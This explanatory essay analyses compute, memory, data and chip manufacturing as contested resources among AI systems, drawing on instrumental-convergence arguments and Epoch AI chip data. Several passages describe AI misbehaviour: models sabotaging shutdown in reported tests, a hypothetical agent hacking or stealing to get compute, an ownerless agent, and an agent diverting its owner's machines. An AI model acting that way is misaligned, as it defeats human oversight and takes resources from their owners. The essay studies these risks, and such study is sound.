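# Compute, Memory, Data and Chip Manufacturing as Contested Resources in a Competition Between AI Systems

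## Who would compete, for what, and how to tell a contested resource from a plentiful one

AI systems run on expensive processors, which need buildings and electricity. Their developers also need data to improve them and factories to supply the next batch of hardware. When many AI systems operate at once, for different owners or with different goals, they may together need more of these inputs than exist. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have written about the consequences, partly because the holder of a scarce input gains power over everyone who needs it, and partly because a shortage may change how AI systems behave toward one another and toward people.

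A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process huge amounts of text, images or practice problems and gradually adjust the weights until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Thousands of copies of one model can run at once, each with its own task and working state. An agent is a model set up to take many steps toward a goal using software tools. A lineage is a model together with its copies and the successors that developers train from it.

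The inputs are compute, memory, data and chip manufacturing. Compute is processing capacity, measured by the number of chips or the number of operations they perform. Memory here mostly means high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor. It must hold the model's weights and, for each running copy, a growing record of the text so far (the KV cache), so it limits how many copies a machine can run. Data is what a model learns from. Chip manufacturing takes place in fabs, factories that make chips on silicon wafers. Fabs limit how fast the world's stock of processors and memory can grow.

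Copying an AI system's weights file leaves the original intact, but running the copy occupies a share of a processor that no other copy can use at the same time. When people talk about AI systems "multiplying", they usually mean copying the file, which takes fewer resources than running the system.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The classic argument is that even AI systems with harmless goals would seek resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that acquiring resources is one of these. A restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win games against good players. More compute would help the robot find better moves and win more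 games, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks, so the robot has reason to do both if they are the easiest ways to get compute and money.

Omohundro also argues that a resource acquired early is available for longer, and that the early holder can stop others from using it. He lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as the ways to get a resource that someone else already holds. He also describes how a rational system would divide its resources among its own parts, moving them around until one more unit would bring the same gain in every part. An analyst can use that idea to guess what a system would seek next. If its processors stand idle because its memory is full, more processors would not help it. Memory is then the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output most.

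The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he holds that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thinks an agent would keep acquiring resources even after it had enough hardware to run comfortably, because spare compute can run the agent faster or for longer, and spare material can become backups and defences.

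His strongest conclusion, though, applies to an agent with no serious rivals. He is much more careful about agents competing with others of similar powers, so his original thesis leaves open what would happen in a contest among AI systems. He writes that such agents may find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort, that a late starter may find everything already taken, and that there are strategic complications "we do not currently fully comprehend".

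In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a narrower claim, which they call the resource constraint thesis. They argue that agents need resources to achieve their goals, and that compute is special because an agent cannot run without it. They compare compute to food, which a person also needs to function. But eating double does not make a person think twice as much, while more compute lets an agent run more copies, take more reasoning steps and use more memory. They also count rights as resources, such as a licence or permission to enter a market. They apply the thesis to the fear that a model might copy its own weights out of a laboratory, arguing that weights stored in a folder do nothing without resources.

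The first claim in the thesis, that an agent needs some minimum amount of compute, is close to true by definition and holds even for an agent with no concern for its own survival. The second claim, that an agent gains from ever more compute, is weaker because it depends on the agent's job.

### The objection from small jobs

An agent whose only task is to book one flight needs a few minutes of processor time, and none after the booking. If most agents are like this, the chess robot argument applies only to a rare case.

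Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more general version of this argument. He separates the claim that a resource would help an agent reach its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and from the far stronger claim that the agent will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In his view, defenders of convergence usually argue that a resource is useful and then assume that the agent will pursue it.

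One argument that small jobs are less reassuring than they seem comes from an article in Scientific American, which describes a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so even this errand gives it a reason to keep running. The argument is sound, but the reason lasts only until the coffee arrives, and it supports keeping what the robot has more than gathering extra.

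Bostrom offers the other reply in a footnote about an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but as long as the agent has nothing better to do, any gain justifies another. Bostrom's argument assumes that using the extra resources has no relevant downside for the agent.

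Competition puts a price on compute, which limits how much an agent with a bounded job will use. Suppose a correct result is worth $100, the chance of an error starts at 10 per cent, and each check cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. The first check is then worth $9, the second 90 cents and the third 9 cents. If the compute for each check costs 50 cents, the agent makes two checks and stops. If compute is free, it never stops. The same agent can therefore use resources without limit when they are idle, but use few when others are bidding for them.

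There have also been attempts to prove convergence mathematically. The best known is a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad examines in detail. They define the power of a situation *s* as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where *V\** is the value of the best course of action from *s* onward, *R(s)* is the reward in *s* itself, γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, and the average runs over the goals the agent might have. They then prove that if *s* offers every option that another situation offers, after a relabelling, *s* has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among situations. Being switched off offers a single option, which is to stay off, so most shuffles favour staying on.

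The theorem does not mention chips or money. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best strategies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this step. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the best strategies will tend to go there and never leave. If we doubt that a real agent would do this, we must also doubt that counting options tells us much about real agents.

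Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the convergence claim but thinks it may predict little, because ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

There is little direct evidence. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one small model on the same 76 scenarios at 16 points in its later training, much of which rewarded it for answers a computer can check. The scenarios cover things like evading shutdown, hacking and self-copying, but none of the six categories is specifically about gathering resources. The share of responses showing the feared kind of reasoning started at 25.0 per cent, peaked at 46.1 per cent and ended at 11.8 per cent. Near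 the peak, the two AI models judging the responses agreed on only 55 per cent of verdicts. Still, the result counts against the idea that more training of this sort steadily produces more such behaviour.

Scarcity, however, does not depend on any of this. If 10,000 agents with small, bounded jobs each need a tenth of a processor for the same hour, they need 1,000 processor-hours in total. A cluster of 500 processors can supply only 500 in that hour, so half the work must wait, although no agent asked for more than its job required. A shortage occurs when total demand exceeds supply at a given moment, and many modest agents can cause one just as a single acquisitive agent can.

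### Three settings for the competition

In the most familiar setting, AI systems work for rival companies or states. The systems need no drive to acquire anything, because people order the chips, knowing that a better model earns money or gives a government some advantage. An analyst predicts demand from budgets and plans, and the rivals compete through prices, contracts and law.

Agents that share one owner's machines compete for quotas, priority and places in a queue, because the owner fixes the total and can reassign any part of it by changing a setting. Arbel and colleagues imagine a swarm of 17 copies in which one copy is allowed to inspect network settings without changing them and another is allowed to approve purchases up to $100. This arrangement fails, they write, if the agent in charge gives full control to another with different goals. Each then has a reason to use up the common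 pool before the other does, and the pool soon runs out.

An ownerless agent, one that no person or organisation controls, has nobody to pay its bills. It would have to earn its compute, receive it as a gift or steal it. It would also struggle to keep what it got, since AI systems have no legal identity with which to hold money or property. It could keep these resources only as long as nobody noticed or somebody tolerated it.

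Competitors with the same need run short of different things in different settings. A state that builds data centres may run short of electricity. An agent inside one of those data centres doesn't deal with the electricity supply but is limited by a cap on processor time. An ownerless agent on a rented server may have most trouble getting a working payment account. A claim that AI systems "will compete for energy" therefore can't be checked until it specifies who would be competing. The settings can also overlap. For example, an agent that works for a company and quietly diverts some of the company's machines to its own project is already partly out of the company's control.

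### Whether copies count as one competitor or many

Two running copies of a model are not necessarily on the same side, even though their weights are identical. Bostrom suggests that for software that can duplicate itself, the survival of a particular copy need not matter much, and that it might be better to count such agents by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. On that view, a thousand copies with the same final goal would count as one competitor.

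Arbel and colleagues point out that some goals are indexical, meaning that they count as achieved only if a particular agent achieves them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, doesn't achieve that goal when a friend climbs it. Copies of a model can share resources freely if their goal is that users get help, but they are rivals if each copy's goal is to be the one that helps. Different instructions can also put copies in conflict. In one of the paper's examples, one copy has to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another has to book the flight to Copenhagen. Both copies might accept any flight, or neither might give way, and the weights alone don't determine which will happen.

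A little evidence on how present models treat their copies comes from tests by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, which Arbel and colleagues cite. Some models sabotaged a shutdown procedure, and these models resisted more when the prompt told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to copies. They may be right, but the added sentence also makes the shutdown sound more serious, which might increase resistance even if the models give no thought to copies. Agents with different tasks do not necessarily compete, either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents with many different tasks that pooled their work, some to the detriment of their own task, but still clashed at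 times over shared infrastructure.

The number of competitors depends on the resource. Suppose 20 companies each run 50 copies of the same model, with each copy working on its own task. In the market for new chips there are 20 competitors, because the companies buy the chips. Within one company's cluster, there may be as many as 50, because each copy needs computing time for its own task. If the developer is deciding whether to keep the model in service, all 1,000 copies may share one interest and so count as a single competitor.

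### Six questions to ask of each resource

Economists classify goods by the first two questions below. The other four concern time, substitutes and force, which matter more when the parties might take resources they cannot buy.

1. Does one user's use leave less for others? If so, the resource is a rival good. The thing to measure is how many can use it at once before anyone's results get worse.
2. Can a holder keep others out? This depends on the cost of a lock, a password or a contract, and on who enforces it.
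3. What can replace it? One needs the amount of the substitute that gives the same output, and its price.
4. How long does new supply take? The delay matters in comparison with the length of the contest.
5. How fast does a stored stock lose value? Some things keep for decades and others cannot be stored at all.
6. Can it be taken intact? The useful figure is the share of its value that survives a seizure.

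For example, suppose forty residents of a block of flats own electric cars and share eight charging points. If each car needs three hours of charging a day, they need 120 charger-hours in total. The eight chargers could supply 192 if they ran around the clock, which would be more than enough.

But the cars are at home only from six in the evening until eight in the morning. In those 14 hours the chargers supply 112 of the 120 charger-hours needed, which leaves almost three cars uncharged. Even that requires somebody to swap cars in the middle of the night. If nobody does, each charger serves one car from six to nine and another from nine until morning, so only 16 of the 40 cars get charged. Chargers are therefore a rival good, and they are scarce at night, although the shortage doesn't show in the daily average. The printed instructions on the wall are neither rival nor scarce, because all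 forty residents can read them.

A card reader would let the building's managers control who parks there and ration spaces by price or by turn. Without one, the first residents home take the spaces, so people start racing to get home earlier, even though the shortage is the same size.

Substitutes can end the contest, and an analyst who counts only chargers would miss this. Suppose ten residents each have a private garage with an ordinary socket, which is slow but good enough for overnight charging. Demand on the shared chargers falls to 90 charger-hours, below the 112 available, so a sensible rota can cover everyone.

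New supply takes as long to add as its slowest part. Buying a ninth charger for the building takes two weeks, but if the local grid connection needs a nine-month upgrade, the wait is nine months.

The charger loses value much more slowly than its output. It lasts perhaps ten years, so it makes sense to hold on to it. But residents can't save up charging time, because an hour that nobody uses at four in the morning is gone by five.

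Taking control of a resource where it stands can be worth far more than carrying it off. A thief who tears an electric car charger off the wall gets a box and a cable without the electrical supply that made them useful, while a resident who parks in the charging space and refuses to move gets the charger's full value. Security that only prevents removal will therefore miss the more profitable kind of theft.

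The answers have to be read together, because a rival good that anyone can replace by tomorrow is hardly worth fighting over. One that keeps its value, takes years to produce and is easy to lock up gives whoever gets it first the advantage that Omohundro attributed to early movers. Ownership also matters. If a single car-sharing company owned all forty cars, the building would still be 8 charger-hours short every night, but there would be no dispute because a manager would decide which three cars stay in the garage.

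## Counting compute and finding out who controls it

Whether AI systems would fight over compute depends on how much there is, how quickly more arrives, and who decides what runs on it. There is no public register of AI chips, so analysts rely on estimates. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation with three linked datasets. The first counts chips sold, the second assigns them to owners, and the third estimates how much computing power five leading developers use.

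### Estimating the world total from sales

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, but they report revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* starts from those reports and adds prices, analysts' estimates and press coverage for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, then uses estimated prices to work out how many of each the company shipped. Finally, it converts all the companies' chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

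Suppose a company reports $30 billion of AI chip revenue in one quarter. A third came from an older model priced at $25,000 and the rest from a newer one at $40,000, so it sold 400,000 older chips and 500,000 newer ones. If the older model is as fast as an H100 and the newer one is 2.5 times as fast, the company sold the equivalent of 1.65 million H100s. But if the newer chip sold for $50,000, the company sold only 400,000 of them, and the total falls by 15 per cent to 1.4 million. Most of Epoch's 90 per cent ranges are wider than that, with the top about twice the bottom.

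In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Because chips take time to install, about 16 million were running at that point if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

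The total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 per cent range: 2.7 to 4.1), according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. In May, Epoch expected 2026 to resemble 2025, when the stock roughly tripled. That would put total sales near 60 million by the end of 2026.

Epoch does not subtract chips that have worn out or gone out of service, but this matters little while growth is this fast. The hardware lasts perhaps three to six years, and if the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old make up less than 4 per cent of it. The omission would matter much more if growth stopped.

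### What the H100 equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chips to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

Counts in H100 equivalents use peak speeds from specification sheets. If two fleets have the same peak speed, but one runs at 40 per cent of it and the other at 30 per cent, the first does a third more work. The counts also ignore memory, which often limits how many users a chip can serve. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, has about 15 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory. A fleet of H20s therefore looks much weaker in H100 equivalents than it is at answering users' questions.

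Chip totals also leave out location. A hundred thousand chips in one building with fast connections can train a single large model. The same chips spread over 500 sites would be hard to use for that, but they could run many separate copies of a finished model well. An analyst should therefore determine whether the competitors need to train models or run them before comparing their totals.

### From owners to users

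Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on equipment and buildings. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at about 11 per cent. If that share had stayed fixed in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment while Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch raised the share to about 13 per cent. Epoch treats Google's and Amazon's own chips as belonging to those companies, and it doesn't explicitly model chips smuggled into China.

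Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter.

The ranking of users is quite different from the ranking of owners. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, while Google and Meta own a great deal that their AI laboratories don't use, because it is used to serve cloud customers or to select the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025. The last column shows each as a share of the 16 million H100 equivalents probably running at the time.

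| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Share of running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

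Together the five used about 38 per cent. With the slower installation time, only 12 million would be running, and the same fleets would make up 51 per cent. Even the claim that frontier developers use less than half of the world's compute therefore depends on how long chips take to install.

The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because two methods give similar results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives 1.74 million from Nvidia's sales mix and the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI disclosed its data centres had at the end of 2025. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion by the going price per chip-hour gives 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

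Frontier developers have so far grown by taking a larger share of a fast-growing total supply of compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI of how long this could last, two companies start with 20 per cent of world compute between them and quadruple their fleets each year while the world total triples. Their combined share reaches 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that, neither can grow much faster than the chip industry without taking share from the other. Rental prices for compute had already risen by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

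### Owning, renting, scheduling and switching off

The question of who has the compute at a single site can have four correct answers. Much of Anthropic's model Claude runs on Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built. Epoch AI counts about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the project's Indiana campus, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. It presumes that Anthropic is the only user or by far the largest.

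| Kind of control | What it allows | Who has it in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | Selling the chips, or choosing the next tenant when a contract ends | Amazon |
| Renting | Using the capacity on agreed terms until the contract ends | Anthropic |
| Scheduling | Choosing which job runs next, and stopping one at once | Mostly Anthropic's staff and the software they run |
| Cutting power | Stopping every job on the site | Amazon inside the fence, the electricity supplier outside it |

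Owners have the most lasting control, but it works slowly. If Amazon wanted the chips for itself, it would have to break the contract or wait for it to end. Whoever schedules the jobs can move thousands of chips from one project to another in minutes without owning any of them. Scheduling is also the only kind of control that agents sharing one owner's machines can get.

Developers do not always schedule the chips that run their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Epoch estimates that these services made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and notes that a developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models may have added up to 25 per cent to OpenAI's compute, and the table of users leaves out that compute.

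Some companies rent compute to their competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and in 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent it all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year, which also covers part of a second site. A landlord that competes with its tenant gains from the tenant's success as long as the rent is worth more than the customers it loses to the tenant, and it can reconsider when the contract ends.

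### Electricity

Chips need electricity to produce compute, and nobody can save unused processor time for later. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work of about 1,210 H100s. A competitor with a fixed power supply can raise its compute by three quarters by replacing H100s with GB200s, so two sites with equal power may have very different amounts of compute.

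The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips then needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch's power figures cover only the chips' maximum draw. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much, so the total was probably nearer 20 gigawatts.

Electricity is a small part of what compute costs. If cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent to an H100's draw and power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the chip for an hour uses about 13 cents of electricity. Renting it for an hour cost around $1.95 in 2024. A competitor could therefore pay three times the normal price for power with little effect on its total costs. Getting a large power connection is much harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by The Economist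 of at least 20 American data-centre projects that ended in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Several parties can switch off a data center. The site's operator can shut down a rack or a whole building. The electricity supplier can disconnect the site, and a grid operator can order large users to cut their demand in an emergency. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites above 75 megawatts to have equipment for such cuts. Batteries and diesel generators can keep a site running for minutes or days after it loses grid power. A site with its own gas turbines may hardly depend on the grid, in which case the gas supplier is the outside party that can cut its power.

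### How developers and public centres divide the time

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving customers. In 2024, research and training took a larger share. Most research and training compute goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote Epoch's estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs for its released models.

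If that pattern still held in 2025, final training runs used about 5 per cent of the fleet, or some 87,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI could then have made its largest run several times bigger without adding chips, by postponing experiments. Outsiders who track chip purchases would miss such a change unless they also knew how the developer schedules its jobs, which developers rarely publish.

Public supercomputers ration time by merit instead of price. In the United States, the Department of Energy gives about 60 per cent of the time on its largest open-science machines to projects that win a yearly competition called INCITE, in which other scientists review the proposals. A second programme serves the department's own priorities, and the laboratories keep a reserve for urgent or exploratory work. Each winning project receives a budget of machine hours, and scheduling software queues its jobs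 and subtracts the hours they use.

An AI system can't outbid anyone for this time, but it could use the budget of a project whose account it can access. It would gain little compute by commercial standards. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. Their combined compute is about 0.3 per cent of what OpenAI was using by the end of that year.

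### Why a hoard of chips loses ground

Suppose a competitor holds 10 per cent of the world's running compute, or 1.6 million of 16 million H100 equivalents, and buys no more. If the world total grows 3.3-fold a year, it reaches 52.8 million after one year, and the competitor's share falls to 3 per cent. After two years the share is below 1 per cent. Across Epoch's range for growth, the share after one year would be between 2.4 and 3.7 per cent.

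To stay at 10 per cent, the competitor needs another 3.7 million H100 equivalents within the year, more than twice what it started with. At $20,000 each, that costs about $74 billion. Keeping a large share therefore depends much more on continuing income than on an early purchase, which weakens Omohundro's argument for acquiring resources early.

Hoarding works better in a short contest. After three months the same stock is still 7.4 per cent of the total, and rivals must wait for deliveries to replace what they have lost. Hoarding also works better if growth stops, for example because of a war or a parts shortage, since everyone's share then stays the same until the chips wear out.

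The hoard becomes more useful with age because better software gets more out of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two thirds each year. But rivals also benefit from better software, so it helps the hoarder catch up only if the hoarder has methods its rivals lack.

### How a 2025 forecast has fared

All of this depends on the growth rate, so the accuracy of past forecasts matters. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research, came with a detailed forecast of chip supply. In that forecast, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the global supply to reach 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

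Dean's first number was very close to Epoch's count of 20 million sold and about 16 million running, and the two sources define the unit in nearly the same way. But it was close because two errors cancelled out. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and expected the total to roughly double in 2025, while Epoch's figures imply that it started at about 6.7 million and tripled. If the stock tripled again in 2026, Dean's figure for that year is too low by a third, and the world will pass 100 million around the middle of 2027 instead of at the end of that year.

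Dean also expected compute to become concentrated, with the leading company's fleet growing 3.4-fold a year to reach 15 to 20 per cent of the world total by the end of 2027. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, to 11 per cent of the total, so concentration is slightly ahead of his forecast. His estimate of 15 gigawatts for all AI data centres in 2025 looks low, since Epoch's data suggest about 20.

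Dean's predictions about who would own the compute were less accurate. He expected xAI's own share of the world's compute to grow from 2 to 9 per cent by 2027, driven by its AI business, but by September 2026 xAI was renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. It is too early to test his prediction that, by the end of 2027, the leading company will spend about 35 per cent of its compute on research experiments, 20 per cent on generating training data, and only 5 to 10 per cent on running AI researchers.

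### Can more research labour make up for scarce compute?

A developer with few chips might hope to win through better ideas, particularly if AI systems can do the research. The usual objection is that ideas must be tested, which takes compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to the claim that AI could speed up its own progress without new hardware.

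Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *K* is research compute, *L* is labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and when it is below 1 they are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. Suppose γ is one half and a developer gets 100 times as much labour with the same compute. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour can take it past double.

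To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. The companies shifted heavily towards compute, which gave an estimate of 2.58, so compute looked like a good substitute for workers.

Their second model assumes that a useful experiment must grow along with the best models. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used for training. A developer with ten times the chips whose main training run is also ten times larger can run no more of these experiments than before. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve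 nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number is strong evidence. There are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had one report of the ratio of research to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which is one of the two quantities the second model is about. In the first model, a different way of calculating compute prices lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is slightly below 1 instead of above it.

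The paper does establish that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with the models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on this mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers already make some predictions from very small runs, and more research could improve them. Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu had already answered that better software makes the main training run more effective by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. That is right as long as the developer keeps enlarging its best model, but it could instead stop doing so for a while and use the saved compute to run more experiments.

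Progress also need not stall soon if compute and research labour are complements. In the example above, effort could at most double because compute had half the weight. If compute had a weight of one tenth and σ stayed at 0.5, effort could increase at most tenfold. A developer whose researchers are already short of time could therefore gain a lot from AI labour before a shortage of compute stopped further gains.

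But AI labour also runs on chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000. If expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Chips running AI researchers can't be used at the same time for experiments or customers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves the choice between these uses of compute to later work.

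Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in July 2026, avoid having to choose a value for σ. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with compute and human labour held fixed, and their condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both growth rates are set at roughly threefold a year, so this term equals 1. The last term, about 6.5, is how strongly a model's capability responds to more efficient software. The middle term must then exceed 0.15, which means one extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has to raise research effort by more than 15 per cent.

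The actual figure seems to be about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported in a 2026 survey that AI had made them four times as productive. The 9 per cent comes from spreading that fourfold gain evenly over the 16 points. The authors think fourfold is very likely too high, in which case the actual figure would be further below the threshold. But the rate may have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold.

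In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the same researchers add that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), more compute speeds up progress but does not determine whether progress feeds on itself. That depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next, compared with how quickly further progress gets harder.

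When two developers compete, σ determines whether the one with fewer chips can make up for the shortage with more labour. Suppose one developer has a tenth of the other's research compute, and γ is again one half. If σ is 2, it can match its rival's research effort with just under three times the labour. If σ is 0.5, it cannot exceed a fifth of that effort, however many researchers it runs.

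## Working out how many copies the available memory can run

Chip totals in H100 equivalents leave out memory, but AI agents often fill a machine's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before they use all of its processing capacity. The same stock of chips can run anywhere from 3 million copies to more than 300 million, depending on how much text each copy is working with and how fast it has to write.

### What each copy keeps in memory

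A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next one, it uses every token in its context, which is the text it has read and written so far on the task. For each of those tokens, every layer of the model needs two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. Recalculating them all for each new token would waste a lot of arithmetic, so the software calculates them once and keeps them in the KV cache.

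Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of one copy's cache in bytes as

$$\text{cache}=2\,L\,n\,d\,s\,w$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *n* is the number of key-value pairs a layer keeps for each token, *d* is the length of each key or value, *s* is the number of tokens in the context and *w* is the number of bytes per number. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers with 8 pairs each, 128 numbers in each key or value and 2 bytes per number. That makes 327,680 bytes per token, or 42 GB for a context of 128,000 tokens.

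The weights take another 140 GB, but all the copies on a machine can share them. With 128,000-token contexts, the caches take 420 GB for ten copies and 4,200 GB for a hundred.

### Capacity, bandwidth and stored notes

Memory capacity is the number of bytes memory can hold, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from it per second. Bandwidth also limits how many copies can run at a useful speed, because generating each token in a standard model requires reading the weights and the copy's whole cache. A machine may have room for another copy but be unable to read that copy's cache often enough to run it at a useful speed.

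An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A single copy needs only about one operation per byte, so the processor is idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Operators therefore run many copies in step, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the number of copies at which reading the weights takes exactly as long as the arithmetic:

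$$b^*=\frac{p\,C}{2B}$$

where *p* is the number of bytes per weight, *C* is the chip's operations per second and *B* is its bandwidth. For an H100 and 2-byte weights, the answer is again 295. The formula assumes short contexts and a model that uses all its weights for every token. With long contexts this way of saving stops working, as Singh points out, because each added copy brings its own cache to read.

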